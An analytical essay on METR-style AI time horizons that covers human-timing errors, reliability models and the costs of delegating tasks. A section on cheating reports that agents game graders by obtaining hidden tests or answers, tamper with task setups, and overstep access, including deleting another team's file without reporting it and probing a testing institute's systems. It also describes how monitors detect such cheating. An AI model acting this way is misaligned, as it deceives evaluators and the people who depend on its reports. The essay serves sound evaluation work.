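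Witkin also suspects that models have seen some of the answers. About 34% of the tasks in the full HCAST collection have public solutions. Witkin could identify 35 of the 46 HCAST task families in METR's first set. Eleven of those had public solutions, and another ten had public tasks but no public solutions. A model that memorised a solution during training would pass without having the skill the task is meant to test. METR reduces this problem by keeping some of its tasks private, but it can't tell from a high success rate alone whether a model remembered a solution or worked it out. Memorisation would distort the trend most if newer models had memorised more than older ones. METR could test for this by comparing each model's results on public and private tasks that take humans the same time.

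The objection to the human times is more fundamental, because every horizon depends on them. METR recruited the 140 people it timed on the HCAST tasks mainly through its employees' professional contacts. For the first set, it used 286 successful attempts at 97 tasks, about three per task. Witkin considers the group far too small, and drawn from too narrow a circle, to represent software engineers in general.

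They were also paid by the hour, between $50 and $100, so a slow worker earned more, but bonuses encouraged speed. Anybody who succeeded received half the hourly rate multiplied by the average time people spent on the task, and the fastest person received the full rate multiplied by that average. If a task took four hours on average and paid $100 an hour, taking an extra hour earned $100 but could forfeit the $400 bonus for the fastest time. This gave people good reason to hurry only if they thought they could still be the fastest. It is unclear whether the payments made people faster or slower overall. If people did work slowly, the tasks look longer than they are, and so do the models' horizons.

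METR thinks its human times are probably longer than people who do such work every day would need, because its contractors come to each task without background. Excluding failed attempts biases the times downward, since the people who gave up might have needed much longer.

ErnestScribbler (2026), a pseudonymous writer on the forum LessWrong, estimated how much such errors could matter in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* by rerunning METR's analysis, treating the human times as uncertain. Accounting for failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. If METR's contractors as a group were unusually slow or fast, by as much as individual contractors differ from one another, every horizon would move by a factor of 2.3, so a 12-hour horizon might really be about 5 hours or about 28 hours.

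The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, because an error that makes every task look twice as long also doubles every model's horizon and leaves the ratio between an old model and a new one unchanged. An error can change the trend only if the percentage error varies with task length. ErnestScribbler describes one such error that can't be ruled out from METR's public data. If METR gave its hardest tasks to its most skilled people, those tasks would look shorter than they should, and horizons would be growing faster than the chart shows.

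Witkin is therefore right to distrust the exact number of hours, and anyone who bets on a particular horizon should expect others to dispute it. The objections to the human sample do much less to weaken the finding that horizons have grown exponentially on this kind of task. To overturn that finding, a critic would need to show that the errors differ systematically between short and long tasks, which Witkin's evidence about recruitment and pay doesn't do.

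### What a horizon does not mean

An agent with a two-hour horizon can still fail at tasks that take a person less than two hours. The model in the worked example has a horizon of 2.4 hours but fails one in ten attempts at 15-minute tasks. It is less reliable when it must finish several such tasks in a row, because each task adds another chance of failure. As the previous section explained, a two-hour horizon also doesn't mean that the agent can run for two hours.

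The horizon also applies only to the kinds of work METR tested, mainly software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude. If the difference were a thousandfold, a model with an eight-hour horizon in one kind of work would have a horizon of about half a minute in another.

Even within software, an eight-hour horizon doesn't mean that a model can do a programmer's job, which also involves finding out what colleagues want and deciding which problem to work on. The eight hours are also the time a newcomer would need. Naam reports an estimate that a specialist may finish some of METR's tasks up to ten times faster than the people METR timed. At ten times the speed, a task METR lists at eight hours would take 48 minutes.

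## How reliable is reliable enough

In May 2026, days after METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objected in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that a graph of 50% success does not measure reliable performance at all. Marcus accepted that Mythos could do nearly everything in METR's task set at that level, but said the same tasks would leave plenty of room for improvement at 80% and more at 95%. Marcus argued that without data at 95% or 99%, nobody knows whether progress at those levels will continue.

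METR agrees that the data are missing. It explains that measuring a 99% horizon would require many more tasks, and very short ones, which are harder to design and to time people on. In its note on limits, METR says it would need about 300 highly varied tasks in each band of lengths. That is close to the 299 straight passes needed to establish a 99% success rate, by the same calculation that gave 59 for 95%. METR's January set had only 228 tasks across all lengths. Almost all of the 300 would also have to be sound, because if 2% were impossible, METR would have to report a 99% horizon of zero for every model.

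METR expects horizons at higher success rates to follow a similar trend, because the 50% and 80% horizons have done so. Toby Ord (2025) points out in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* that in METR's first paper, the 50% horizon doubled every 212 days and the 80% horizon every 213. The 50% threshold therefore didn't create the exponential trend, though it does make the horizons much longer than a stricter threshold would. METR's figures stop at 80%, so any estimate for 99% has to come from a theory of how success falls as tasks get longer.

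### A constant risk of failure

Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, proposed the simplest such theory. Suppose every minute of human work in a task carries the same small risk *r* that the agent makes a fatal mistake. The agent gets through one minute with probability 1 − *r*, through two minutes with probability (1 − *r*)², and through *t* minutes with probability (1 − *r*)^*t*. Let *h* be the length at which this probability reaches one half. The agent then completes a task of length 2*h* a quarter of the time and a task of length 3*h* an eighth of the time. In general,

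*p*(*t*) = 2^(−*t*/*h*)

Radioactive decay follows the same formula, so Ord calls *h*, which is also METR's 50% horizon, the agent's half-life. Statisticians call the risk per unit of time a hazard, so this is known as the constant-hazard model. Under this model, an agent with a 50% chance of finishing Monday's work has only a 25% chance of finishing both Monday's and Tuesday's.

Turning the formula round gives the longest task the agent can do at any success rate *p*:

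*t* = *h* × ln *p* / ln 0.5

The 80% horizon is 0.32 times the length of the 50% horizon, the 90% horizon is 0.15 times, and the 99% horizon is 0.0145 times, or about one-seventieth. Each further nine of reliability (99.9%, 99.99% and so on) shortens the horizon by a factor of about ten.

When Ord wrote, the best model in METR's data was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes. The ratio was 0.25, reasonably close to the predicted 0.32 given how noisy the estimates were. Ord also plotted the decay curve over METR's results for six models and judged, without a formal statistical comparison, that it fitted about as well as METR's own curve, although it has one adjustable number instead of two.

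Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, derive the same relationship from steps instead of minutes. If an agent gets each step right with probability *a*, and one wrong step ruins the task, it completes *n* steps with probability *a*^*n*. Setting this equal to the required success rate *p* gives

*n* = ln *p* / ln *a*

An agent that gets 99% of its steps right can complete tasks of about 69 steps at a 50% success rate, 22 steps at 80%, and a single step at 99%. If it gets 99.9% of its steps right, those lengths rise to 693, 223 and 10. Improving per-step accuracy by 0.9 percentage points therefore lets the agent complete tasks about ten times as long at the same success rate.

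Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026) note in *Two AI Metrics Diverged* that, for small error rates, the number of steps an agent can complete with probability *p* of success is roughly −ln *p* divided by the error rate per step, so halving the error rate doubles the number of steps. They give the example of two software engineers. One checks the agent's code after each batch of work that would take a human a few hours, and wants as much of it as possible to be right. Since that share can't exceed 100%, this engineer sees less and less difference between models as they improve. The other wants the agent to do the longest tasks it can at a tolerable error rate, and continues to see gains from the same improvements.

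The step formula assumes that accuracy stays constant, that one step doesn't affect the next and that the agent never repairs a mistake. Sinha and colleagues use it only as an illustration. In their experiments, accuracy at each step fell as the task went on. Real agents also repair some of their mistakes.

Both versions of the theory predict the same ratio of the 80% horizon to the 50% horizon. In the step version, this ratio is ln 0.8 / ln 0.5, or about 0.32, whatever the accuracy per step. If the number of steps in a task is proportional to the time it takes a human, comparing the two horizons tests both versions.

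### The prediction for Claude Opus 4.6

METR's data on Claude Opus 4.6 allow such a comparison at a much longer horizon than Ord had. The model's 50% horizon was 12 hours, but its original 80% horizon was only about 70 minutes, calculated from METR's statement that the corrected figure of 1 hour 16 minutes is 9% higher. The ratio is about 0.10, less than a third of what constant hazard predicts.

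The table shows what the two curves imply at each success rate. METR's analysis covers only 50% and 80%, so the lower two figures in its column come from extending the logistic curve, using the steepness (*β* = 0.6) that the 50% and 80% horizons imply.

| Success rate | Constant hazard | METR's curve |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 12 hours | 12 hours |
| 80% | 3.9 hours | 70 minutes |
| 95% | 53 minutes | 5 minutes |
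| 99% | 10 minutes | 19 seconds |

Neither 99% figure is a measurement, and the 19 seconds depends heavily on a few failures on very easy tasks. METR showed this by altering Opus 4.6's record so that it passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. Although this strictly improved the record, the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while the 80% horizon almost doubled to more than two hours. A logistic curve predicts near-certain success on very short tasks, so failures on them make the whole fitted curve shallower. On the altered record, the same formula would put the 99% horizon at about four minutes. METR also mentions research suggesting that people fail 0.5% to 1% of trivial tasks, so a person might barely have a 99% horizon either.

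The gap at 80% is smaller in other analyses but doesn't disappear. METR tried several other curves and corrected for errors in the human times. In four of the corrected analyses of the full task set, the 80% horizon is 0.17 to 0.20 times the 50% horizon. Constant hazard therefore overestimates how reliably Opus 4.6 does tasks shorter than its 50% horizon, and probably underestimates how reliably it does longer ones. For a 24-hour task, constant hazard predicts a 25% success rate and METR's curve predicts 40%, though METR has few tasks of that length to test this on.

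### Easy tasks and hard tasks of the same length

One explanation is that the risk of failure, or hazard, falls as an agent gets further into a task. Hamilton (2026) found a constant hazard implausible, partly because a two-day task is probably different in kind from a two-hour one. Hamilton instead fitted a Weibull curve, whose extra parameter, *k*, lets the hazard change. The hazard falls if *k* is below 1, stays constant if *k* is 1, and rises if *k* is above 1. The estimates were below 1 for every model. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, Ord gave up the constant hazard because of these estimates. Ord reports *k* values of about 0.6 for AI agents and 0.37 for people, so a person with the same 50% horizon as an agent would do better on very long tasks and worse on very short ones.

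The other explanation is that some tasks are harder than others of the same length, a possibility Ord had raised in a footnote to the 2025 paper. If Opus 4.6 always succeeded on half of all tasks, and had a constant hazard with a half-life of 1.6 hours on the other half, it would complete 60% of the hard half at 70 minutes and almost none of it at 12 hours. Its overall success rates would then be 80% and 50%. This invented mixture reproduces the model's 80% and 50% horizons, although the hazard is constant within every task. The overall hazard seems to fall because the early failures are nearly all on hard tasks, so the attempts that survive longest are mostly at easy ones.

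The 99% horizon is about 3 minutes under the mixture and about 7 seconds under a Weibull curve through the same two points. Ord notes that the Weibull and METR's curve fit the data about equally well yet can differ by a factor of 20 at 99%, and concludes that horizons at this level are deeply uncertain. Marcus is right about this, and more calculation with the same data won't reduce the uncertainty.

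METR's curve can't show which explanation is correct. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that whenever the 80% horizon is at most a quarter of the 50% horizon, some mixture of constant-hazard tasks reproduces the curve exactly. Repeated runs of the same task provide more information. If the hazard within a task is constant, succeeding at a one-hour task four times in a row means getting through four hours of risk. The 50% horizon for four successes in a row should therefore be a quarter of the ordinary one, for any mix of easy and hard tasks that is the same at every task length. If the agent always passed some tasks and always failed the others, the two horizons would be equal.

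The real figure lies between these extremes. Zhao cites an analysis of METR's data by Alfredo Merlet Echavarría, in which the horizon for four successes in a row was on average 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter than the ordinary one. An agent's results on the same task are therefore more consistent than a constant hazard would produce. Fithian's count of sets in which every run had the same result also supports this, as do GPT-5's results on tasks near its horizon.

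Differences between tasks thus explain at least part of the gap, and the case for a falling hazard is weaker than Ord's revision suggests. Zhao found no falling hazard for any model in the repeated runs. For the five strongest models in METR's older data, the runs suggested a rising hazard, as if mistakes accumulated. The cause may instead be that difficulty grows faster than the time people need. The result is also fragile, because in the newer data the rising hazard disappears for the strongest models when Zhao uses only tasks on which METR had timed people.

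The spread in difficulty also makes "80% reliable" ambiguous. In *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, Jonas Moss (2026) distinguishes between succeeding 80% of the time on a task of average difficulty for its length and doing so on a task drawn at random from all tasks of that length. The second standard is stricter, because very hard tasks lower the average success rate more than very easy ones raise it. For one leading model, probably Claude Opus 4.5, Moss estimated 80% horizons of about 110 minutes by the first standard and 5 minutes by the second. METR's estimate was 42 minutes.

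Moss at first concluded that METR had overstated its 80% horizons about tenfold by using the first meaning. METR's staff replied that they fit their curve to all runs at each length, which is closer to the second meaning. Moss then withdrew that part of the criticism. A statistician who works with METR had also built a model based on the second meaning and got 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's for recent models. He or she suspected that Moss had counted errors in the estimated human times as real differences in difficulty. Even when the meaning is settled, estimates of an 80% horizon from nearly the same runs can differ more than tenfold.

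### How much reliability a job needs

How reliable an agent must be depends on what a failure costs and who catches it. Suppose a person would do an eight-hour task for $800 and an agent's attempt costs $50. Somebody checks the result, the check catches every failure, and a person then redoes the failed task for $800. If *c* is the cost of the check and *p* the agent's chance of success, the average cost of delegating the task is

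50 + *c* + (1 − *p*) × 800

Delegating the task costs less than giving it to a person for $800 when the agent's success rate, *p*, is greater than (50 + *c*) / 800, where $50 is the cost of an attempt and *c* is the cost of checking the result. If the check costs $100, as it might with an automated test suite or a quick look at a web page, the agent needs to succeed only 19% of the time. If the check takes $600 worth of someone's time, perhaps because they must retrace a legal argument, the agent needs to succeed 81% of the time.

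If no one checks the agent's work, a failure costs as much as the damage it does. If that is $10,000, the average cost of delegation is 50 + (1 − *p*) × 10,000, and the agent has to succeed more than 92.5% of the time. At $100,000, the threshold is 99.25%. METR has remarked that some tasks need at least 98% reliability, which is the threshold in this example when a failure costs $37,500.

For Opus 4.6, the two curves differ by a factor of more than 30 at 99%, but they give nearly the same success rate on an eight-hour task: 56% on METR's curve and 63% with constant hazard. Both rates are far above 19% and well below 81%. If the model did as well on a company's tasks as on METR's, it would therefore be worth using for eight-hour jobs that are easy to check, but not for jobs that are hard to check or go unchecked. Marcus's objection is thus strongest for unchecked work, while a 50% horizon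 is a useful and even cautious figure for work that is easy to check.

If the $100 check misses one failure in ten, and each missed failure costs $10,000, the break-even rate rises from 19% to 62%. Careful checking is still worth paying for until the agent is very reliable. When an unnoticed failure costs $10,000, a perfect $100 check saves money as long as the agent succeeds less than 98.9% of the time, and a perfect $600 check saves money below 93.5%.

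People make mistakes too, which lowers the standard an agent has to meet. If the employee also gets one task in 20 wrong and nobody notices, the real cost of the human work is $1,300, and the break-even rate for an unchecked agent falls from 92.5% to 87.5%.

Shorter tasks can require more reliability, because there is less to save while a bad mistake may cost just as much. If a one-hour task costs $100 by hand and $6 by agent, and a failure still costs $10,000, an unchecked agent must succeed at least 99.1% of the time to save money. An agent may therefore be worth using on a long task that is cheap to check before it is worth using on a short one that nobody checks.

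The cost also depends on whether failures are unpredictable or always hit the same tasks. Suppose an agent succeeds half the time and each check of its work costs $100. If a person takes over after every failure, the average cost is $550 per task. If attempts succeed or fail independently, letting the agent retry once before calling in a person lowers the average to $425. If the agent always fails the same half of the tasks, the retry is wasted and the average rises to $625. But a manager who knew which half those were could give them to people from the start and let the agent do the rest unchecked, which would also cost $425 on average.

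Outside METR's tests, agents' failures may be harder to predict. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) reports a Princeton team's tests of agents on general assistant tasks and simulated customer service. The team ran each task five times with reworded instructions, according to the announcement post, *New Paper*, and deliberately introduced faults into the agents' tools. Over 18 months, accuracy improved substantially but reliability only modestly. Agents that could solve a task often failed it on another attempt. Rewording and faults make consistency harder to achieve than in METR's runs, but in ordinary use people also phrase requests differently and tools break. The results give reason to doubt METR's expectation that high-reliability horizons will keep pace with the 50% horizon, although the team measured consistency, not task length.

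Agents also give managers little help in choosing which results to check. According to Princeton's summary of the findings, recent models' confidence matches their average accuracy better than before, but their ability to distinguish the tasks they will solve from the ones they won't has stagnated. If an agent succeeds on 70% of tasks and reports 70% confidence on every one, its confidence matches its average accuracy, but a manager still can't tell which 30% failed.

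## Ruling out successes that should not count

The break-even rates in the previous section are valid only if every recorded pass is a real success, and some are not. The agent may have cheated, the model may have seen the answer in training, the tests may have missed a defect, or a person may have given help that nobody reported. METR has already been unable to give one leading model a usable time horizon because of cheating alone.

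### The GPT-5.6 Sol measurement

Cheating, or reward hacking, means getting a pass from the grader without doing the task as intended. Models can learn to cheat during reinforcement learning when the developer overlooks a shortcut that earns a high score. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes agents that exploited bugs in METR's scoring code or tampered with the task's setup. The models disavowed such strategies when METR asked about them, so they had not simply misunderstood what users want.

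A year later, METR ran OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on its January 2026 task set before the model's release. *Summary of METR's predeployment evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol* (2026) reports more detected cheating than METR had found in any public model it had tested in the same harness. In some runs the model obtained information about hidden tests, and in another task it obtained the expected answer. The time horizon then depended on how METR scored those runs:

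| Runs with cheating | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5–40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13–11,400 hours |
| Counted as successes | More than 270 hours | Not given |

METR considers none of these figures a robust measurement.

An invented example shows how the gap can become so large. Suppose that in ten runs an agent succeeds honestly three times, fails three times and cheats four times. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 50% if the cheating runs are excluded and 70% if cheating counts as success. Going from 30% to 70% multiplies the odds of success by 5.4. If the odds rose that much at every task length, and the curve of success against task length were as shallow as the one for Claude Opus 4.6, the 50% horizon would become 17 times as long.

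Each rule for scoring runs in which a model cheated can mislead. Counting them as failures may understate the model's ability, since it might have solved some of those tasks without cheating. Counting them as successes credits the model with work it didn't do. Excluding them removed all the data for several of METR's most informative long tasks, and it also makes the model look too capable if it cheats mostly when it is stuck.

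An employer who wants finished work should treat cheating as failure, so the 11.3-hour figure, which does the same, is the closest measure of the milestone. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that this is roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and below Claude Mythos. The same figure could be falsely reassuring to somebody worried about dangerous abilities. For that question, METR relied on the long-term trend and on benchmark scores that OpenAI shared, and judged that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art.

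OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve METR's report. METR says the staff checked it for confidential information and that their review changed no conclusions, but it acknowledges that OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions based on non-public information. METR still published the unflattering findings. In its own documentation, OpenAI also acknowledges that the model cheated, as Buntz (2026) reports in *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record*.

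### Cheating rates across models

The latest rates come from Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI security company launched in December 2026. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the test has 25 scenarios in 11 environments and that Gray Swan runs each variant five times. The table gives results for nine of the 20 models.

| Model | Runs with cheating |
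|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The interval for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, so small differences in the table mean little, but the difference between the top and bottom is far too large to be due to chance.

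The scenarios are ordinary, low-stakes jobs in which an agent has an opportunity to cheat. In one, an agent that had to free space in shared file storage deleted a large file another team was using, then finished without reporting the deletion. Gray Swan's definition of cheating is broader than METR's because it includes overstepping a boundary as well as fooling a scorer. The scenarios don't show how often agents cheat on METR's long tasks, or how much work agents can do without cheating.

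Gray Swan, quoted in TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, argues that agents meet opportunities to cheat many times a day and that the rate at which they take them should be very close to zero. This matters more for long tasks. If a job offered 20 independent opportunities, an agent that took 0.8% of them would cheat at least once in 15% of jobs, and an agent that took 4.1% would cheat at least once in 57%.

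Other tests give different rates. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model 'cheats'* reports that Claude Opus 5.5 scored 11% on CheatBench, a test by the nonprofit Center for AI Safety. That was the lowest rate of any model. Muse Spark 1.3 came next at 39%, and Grok reached 78%. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute found cheating in 7.8% to 14.1% of runs when five models attempted cybersecurity tasks. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated in 12.6% of its runs, slightly less often than the older GPT-5.4. Because a rate from one test may not carry over to another, anyone judging a claim needs the cheating rate on the test used to support it.

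The wording of the instructions also affects how often models cheat. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) gave 22 models 23 cybersecurity tasks under three sets of instructions and audited all 1,518 runs. With the ordinary instructions, the models passed 41.5% of the time but solved only 26.1% of tasks without cheating, so more than a third of the passes should not have counted. The strictest instructions, which listed forbidden behaviour and warned that cheating meant automatic failure, reduced the tendency to cheat from 33.0% to 8.5%, although four models cheated more.

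### Finding cheats and remembered answers

METR's time horizon page describes a two-stage check for cheating. Language models and keyword searches scan the run records, and staff flag further runs by hand. Several people then review the flagged runs and agree on any score changes before METR fits its curve. A cheating run that is never flagged still counts as a success, so even the strictest treatment of GPT-5.6 Sol could be too generous.

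*EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) compared several automatic ways to detect cheating with human review and found an AI judge highly effective when the cheating was unambiguous. Keeping some tests hidden from the agent, a common precaution, added very little. Ambiguous cases still need human review. The UK institute treats its own cheating rates as lower bounds because its AI monitor may have missed some cases.

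A model's written reasoning can reveal that it cheated. An AI review of GPT-5's reasoning caught many cases of cheating, according to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025). *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 models and found an explicit rationale in 72% of cheating episodes, as reported in MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), so a reviewer who read only the reasoning could miss many of the rest. Asking the agent afterwards is even less reliable. In the UK institute's experiments, models described their cheating as wrong less than half the time.

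A low rate of detected cheating also needs checking. METR wrote in its GPT-5.6 Sol report that if future models showed far fewer undesirable tendencies, it might worry that they had learned to evade detection. One precaution is to read a random sample of unflagged passes. If a sample of 59 were all honest, reviewers could be 95% confident that fewer than 5% of unflagged passes involved cheating, assuming they would recognise it.

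Witkin suspects that METR's results include answers learned in training. These are harder to detect than answers found online during a run, because the run's record includes web searches but not what the model recalls from training. Gray Swan keeps its test items private for this reason. If only a public task is available, a tester can change it so that the published answer no longer works, then see whether the agent still succeeds.

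### Automatic tests against human reviewers

A solution that involves no cheating can still be unusable. SWE-bench Verified, a standard coding benchmark, consists of 500 real problems from open-source projects. The model receives a description of the problem and the code from before the repair, then writes a change. According to Epoch AI, the change must pass both the tests that failed because of the bug and the tests that already passed. The procedure does not check whether the code is readable or follows the project's conventions.

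*Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (METR, March 2026) tested whether the people who maintain software projects would accept changes written by AI models. Four maintainers from three of SWE-bench's 12 projects reviewed 296 changes by five models, covering 95 problems. Of these changes, 265 had passed the benchmark's automatic tests. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had already accepted, without being told which changes were human-written.

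Maintainers accepted only 68% of the human-written changes, so a rejection doesn't prove that a change is bad. METR corrected for this by dividing each model's acceptance rate by 68%, which turns a rate of 34% into 50%. Even after the correction, maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI-written changes that passed the tests. Acceptance rates averaged 24 percentage points below the benchmark scores with the correction and 35 points below without it.

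Maintainers rejected some changes for style, but others because they broke other code or failed to solve the problem. The gap stayed about the same size when METR counted every change that a maintainer rated as more than 80% of the way to acceptable, so minor flaws alone don't explain it. For 27 problems, METR also had maintainers check changes that had failed the tests. The tests had rejected a valid change on only one of those problems.

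METR doesn't conclude that the agents were incapable of acceptable work. They had one attempt, while a human programmer would normally revise a change after criticism, and better instructions might have prevented many of the style problems. But the study also favoured the agents, since METR removed leftover debugging files by hand and told the maintainers to ignore missing tests. The changes were also small, as the human versions averaged about 17 lines, compared with more than 500 in an earlier METR study of 18 tasks.

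The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025, so the rejection rate for current models may be quite different. METR found weak evidence that acceptance was rising more slowly than benchmark scores, but the difference was not statistically significant when the analysis included only the leading models. Newsroom America reports that models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, one of the judgment tasks in the November 2026 tests by Kinniment and colleagues. The weakness in judgment has therefore persisted in newer models, though these tests give no new acceptance rate for code.

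### Help that the claim leaves out

A good result may also depend more on human help than the announcement suggests. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a pilot study, shows how to report such help. METR randomly assigned participants to Claude Fable 5 or Claude Opus 4.6 and gave each person eight hours of active human time to make an AI training script run faster. With Fable 5, participants needed about 4.4 hours to reach the result that took eight hours with Opus 4.6.

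If METR had published only the faster script, readers might have credited it entirely to the agent. Counting active hours shows that people and agents produced it together, and that the newer model reduced the human share. The count should include time spent choosing the best of several attempts and repairing the work before grading.

### Checks in order

The cheapest checks should come first, so that experts spend their time only on claims that survive them.

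1. Ask how many attempts the agent made and how many hours people worked. A success without these numbers is a demonstration and gives no success rate.
2. Confirm that the task is possible and that the tests really ran, as Sumner did before merging the Bun rewrite. An impossible task can also provoke misconduct. During one that a setup error had made unsolvable, a model tried to get into the UK institute's own systems.
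3. Read the records of all flagged passes and a random sample of the others. Fix the rule for scoring cheating before the test, and publish the results under the alternative rules too.
4. Repeat the test on private tasks written after the model's training.
5. Give the remaining results, unlabelled and mixed with human work, to somebody who would have to use them.

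## Comparing benchmark results with real work

A benchmark score is useful to an employer only if it predicts how well agents will do the employer's own work. Good evidence on this was scarce until September 2026, when OpenAI published success rates for the tasks its research staff give to agents. Google DeepMind followed with a similar chart. Other groups have tried agents on real jobs and graded the results as a manager or client would. In almost all of this evidence, agents do much worse than one would expect from METR's chart, and people disagree about why.

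### OpenAI's record of delegated tasks

OpenAI used an AI agent to classify the jobs its research staff had given to coding agents. It grouped the jobs by an estimate of how long a person would have taken, and calculated success rates only for jobs whose outcome it could establish. It also left out any point on its chart that rested on fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users.

Both the times and the outcomes are less certain than in METR's tests, which use a program to score each result and times measured from people doing many of the tasks. Leaving out uncertain outcomes could also bias the success rates in either direction. If agents clearly succeeded at 40 of 100 jobs, clearly failed at 45, and had unclear results on 15, this method would give a success rate of 47%, while the true rate could be anywhere from 40% to 55%.

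In November, OpenAI published newer figures for jobs that agents completed on their own. Between March and October 2026, the success rate rose from 23% to 46% for jobs of two to four hours and from 13% to 35% for jobs of four to eight hours. Agents in October therefore succeeded more often on the longer jobs than agents in March did on the shorter ones.

These averages hide large differences between kinds of work. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* gives OpenAI's rates for communication, analysis and research infrastructure. A Russian news report, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), gives OpenAI's rates for technical questions and for training and evaluation environments. Some categories are broad and may overlap with narrower ones.

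| Kind of work | Success without help |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Communication | 69% |
| Analysis | 58% |
| Building research infrastructure | 43% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and evaluation | 29% |
| Writing code for inference and serving | 25% |

Inference and serving mean running a finished model to answer users' requests. The low rate for this code is surprising because METR's tasks are mostly software tasks, and agents do comparatively well on them. Skill on coding tests evidently doesn't carry over to every kind of coding.

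The staff's behaviour supports the high rate for technical questions. Several teams at OpenAI used to hold office hours for researchers whose experiments had gone wrong. Attendance fell during 2026, and one team stopped holding sessions. Posts in one of the main channels for technical support also declined. People would probably have kept asking their colleagues if the agents' answers had usually been bad.

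### Naam's comparison with the benchmarks

Naam argues in *The Real World vs the Graphs* that the best-known charts of AI progress may be right about benchmarks but are badly misleading about actual work. Naam bases this argument on a comparison of two estimates of the length of task that agents complete 80% of the time.

Estimates from the companies' internal data are about 16 minutes for OpenAI and nine minutes for Google DeepMind. Naam raised the OpenAI figure to allow for ambiguous or impossible requests and for faulty tools. The chart Google DeepMind published when it released Gemini 4 Argon covers only one period, so it can't show a trend.

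The other estimate is the horizon that benchmarks would predict for the same companies' models. Naam derives it from the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), Epoch AI's scale that combines many benchmarks into one score per model. Among the models METR had tested, the 80% horizon doubled with about every five additional ECI points. Extending that pattern to newer models gives horizons of nearly nine hours for OpenAI, 33 times the real figure, and about six hours for Google, 41 times the real figure. By the same comparison, the original AI 2027 forecast was more than 100 times too high.

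METR's curve offers a rough check on the 16 minutes. OpenAI's October rates can be placed at 2.8 and 5.7 hours, the geometric midpoints of the two bands. A curve through those points has an 80% horizon of 16 minutes. The close match is partly luck, because Naam's figure includes an upward adjustment, but Naam's result clearly doesn't depend on an eccentric method. Doing the same with the March rates gives a trend:

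| | March | October | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours | 2.6 times |
| 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 1.3 times |

Naam also claims that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's 80% horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than the benchmark trend predicts. Whether the gap is widening matters more than its size. If real work lagged behind benchmarks by a constant factor of 33, it would be about five doublings behind and would reach the same horizon later, but if the factor keeps growing, the benchmark trend is a poor guide to when agents will do long tasks at work.

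The table supports Naam at 80% but much less at 50%. METR's latest doubling time of 3.6 months would multiply a horizon by 3.8 in seven months. The 50% horizon at OpenAI grew somewhat more slowly than that, while the 80% horizon barely moved. But the 80% figures are much more sensitive to small changes in the data, because they lie far below two hours, where the shorter band begins. If agents had completed 33% of the longer jobs in October instead of 35%, the curve would be steeper and the 80% horizon would rise to 24 minutes, even though the agents had done worse. The 50% horizon would hardly change. OpenAI's data are therefore reasonable evidence that agents improved quickly on jobs of a few hours, but weak evidence of how quickly the 80% horizon grew.

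### How much of the gap is real

Part of the gap may come from measuring human time in two different ways. METR times people who are new to a task, whereas OpenAI's staff know their own code and experiments. Naam reports that specialists work up to ten times as fast as METR's contractors. Correcting for even a tenfold difference would only shrink the gaps from factors of 33 and 41 to about three and four, so familiarity can't explain the whole gap, as Naam also argues.

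METR's chart puts Claude Mythos Preview's 50% horizon at about 16 hours, and Naam's rule gives OpenAI's newer models an 80% horizon a little more than twice as long as Mythos Preview's. If their 50% horizon is also twice as long, it would be 32 hours, or about 14 times the 2.2 hours calculated from OpenAI's data. A tenfold correction might explain nearly all of that difference.

This reply depends on whose working time the classifier estimated, which OpenAI has not specified. Its September method describes the estimate only as the time "a human" would take. If the estimates are for one of OpenAI's own engineers, the correction is fair. If they are for a skilled outsider, they are already comparable to METR's times, and familiarity explains little. OpenAI could find out by asking staff to time themselves on a random sample of the jobs.

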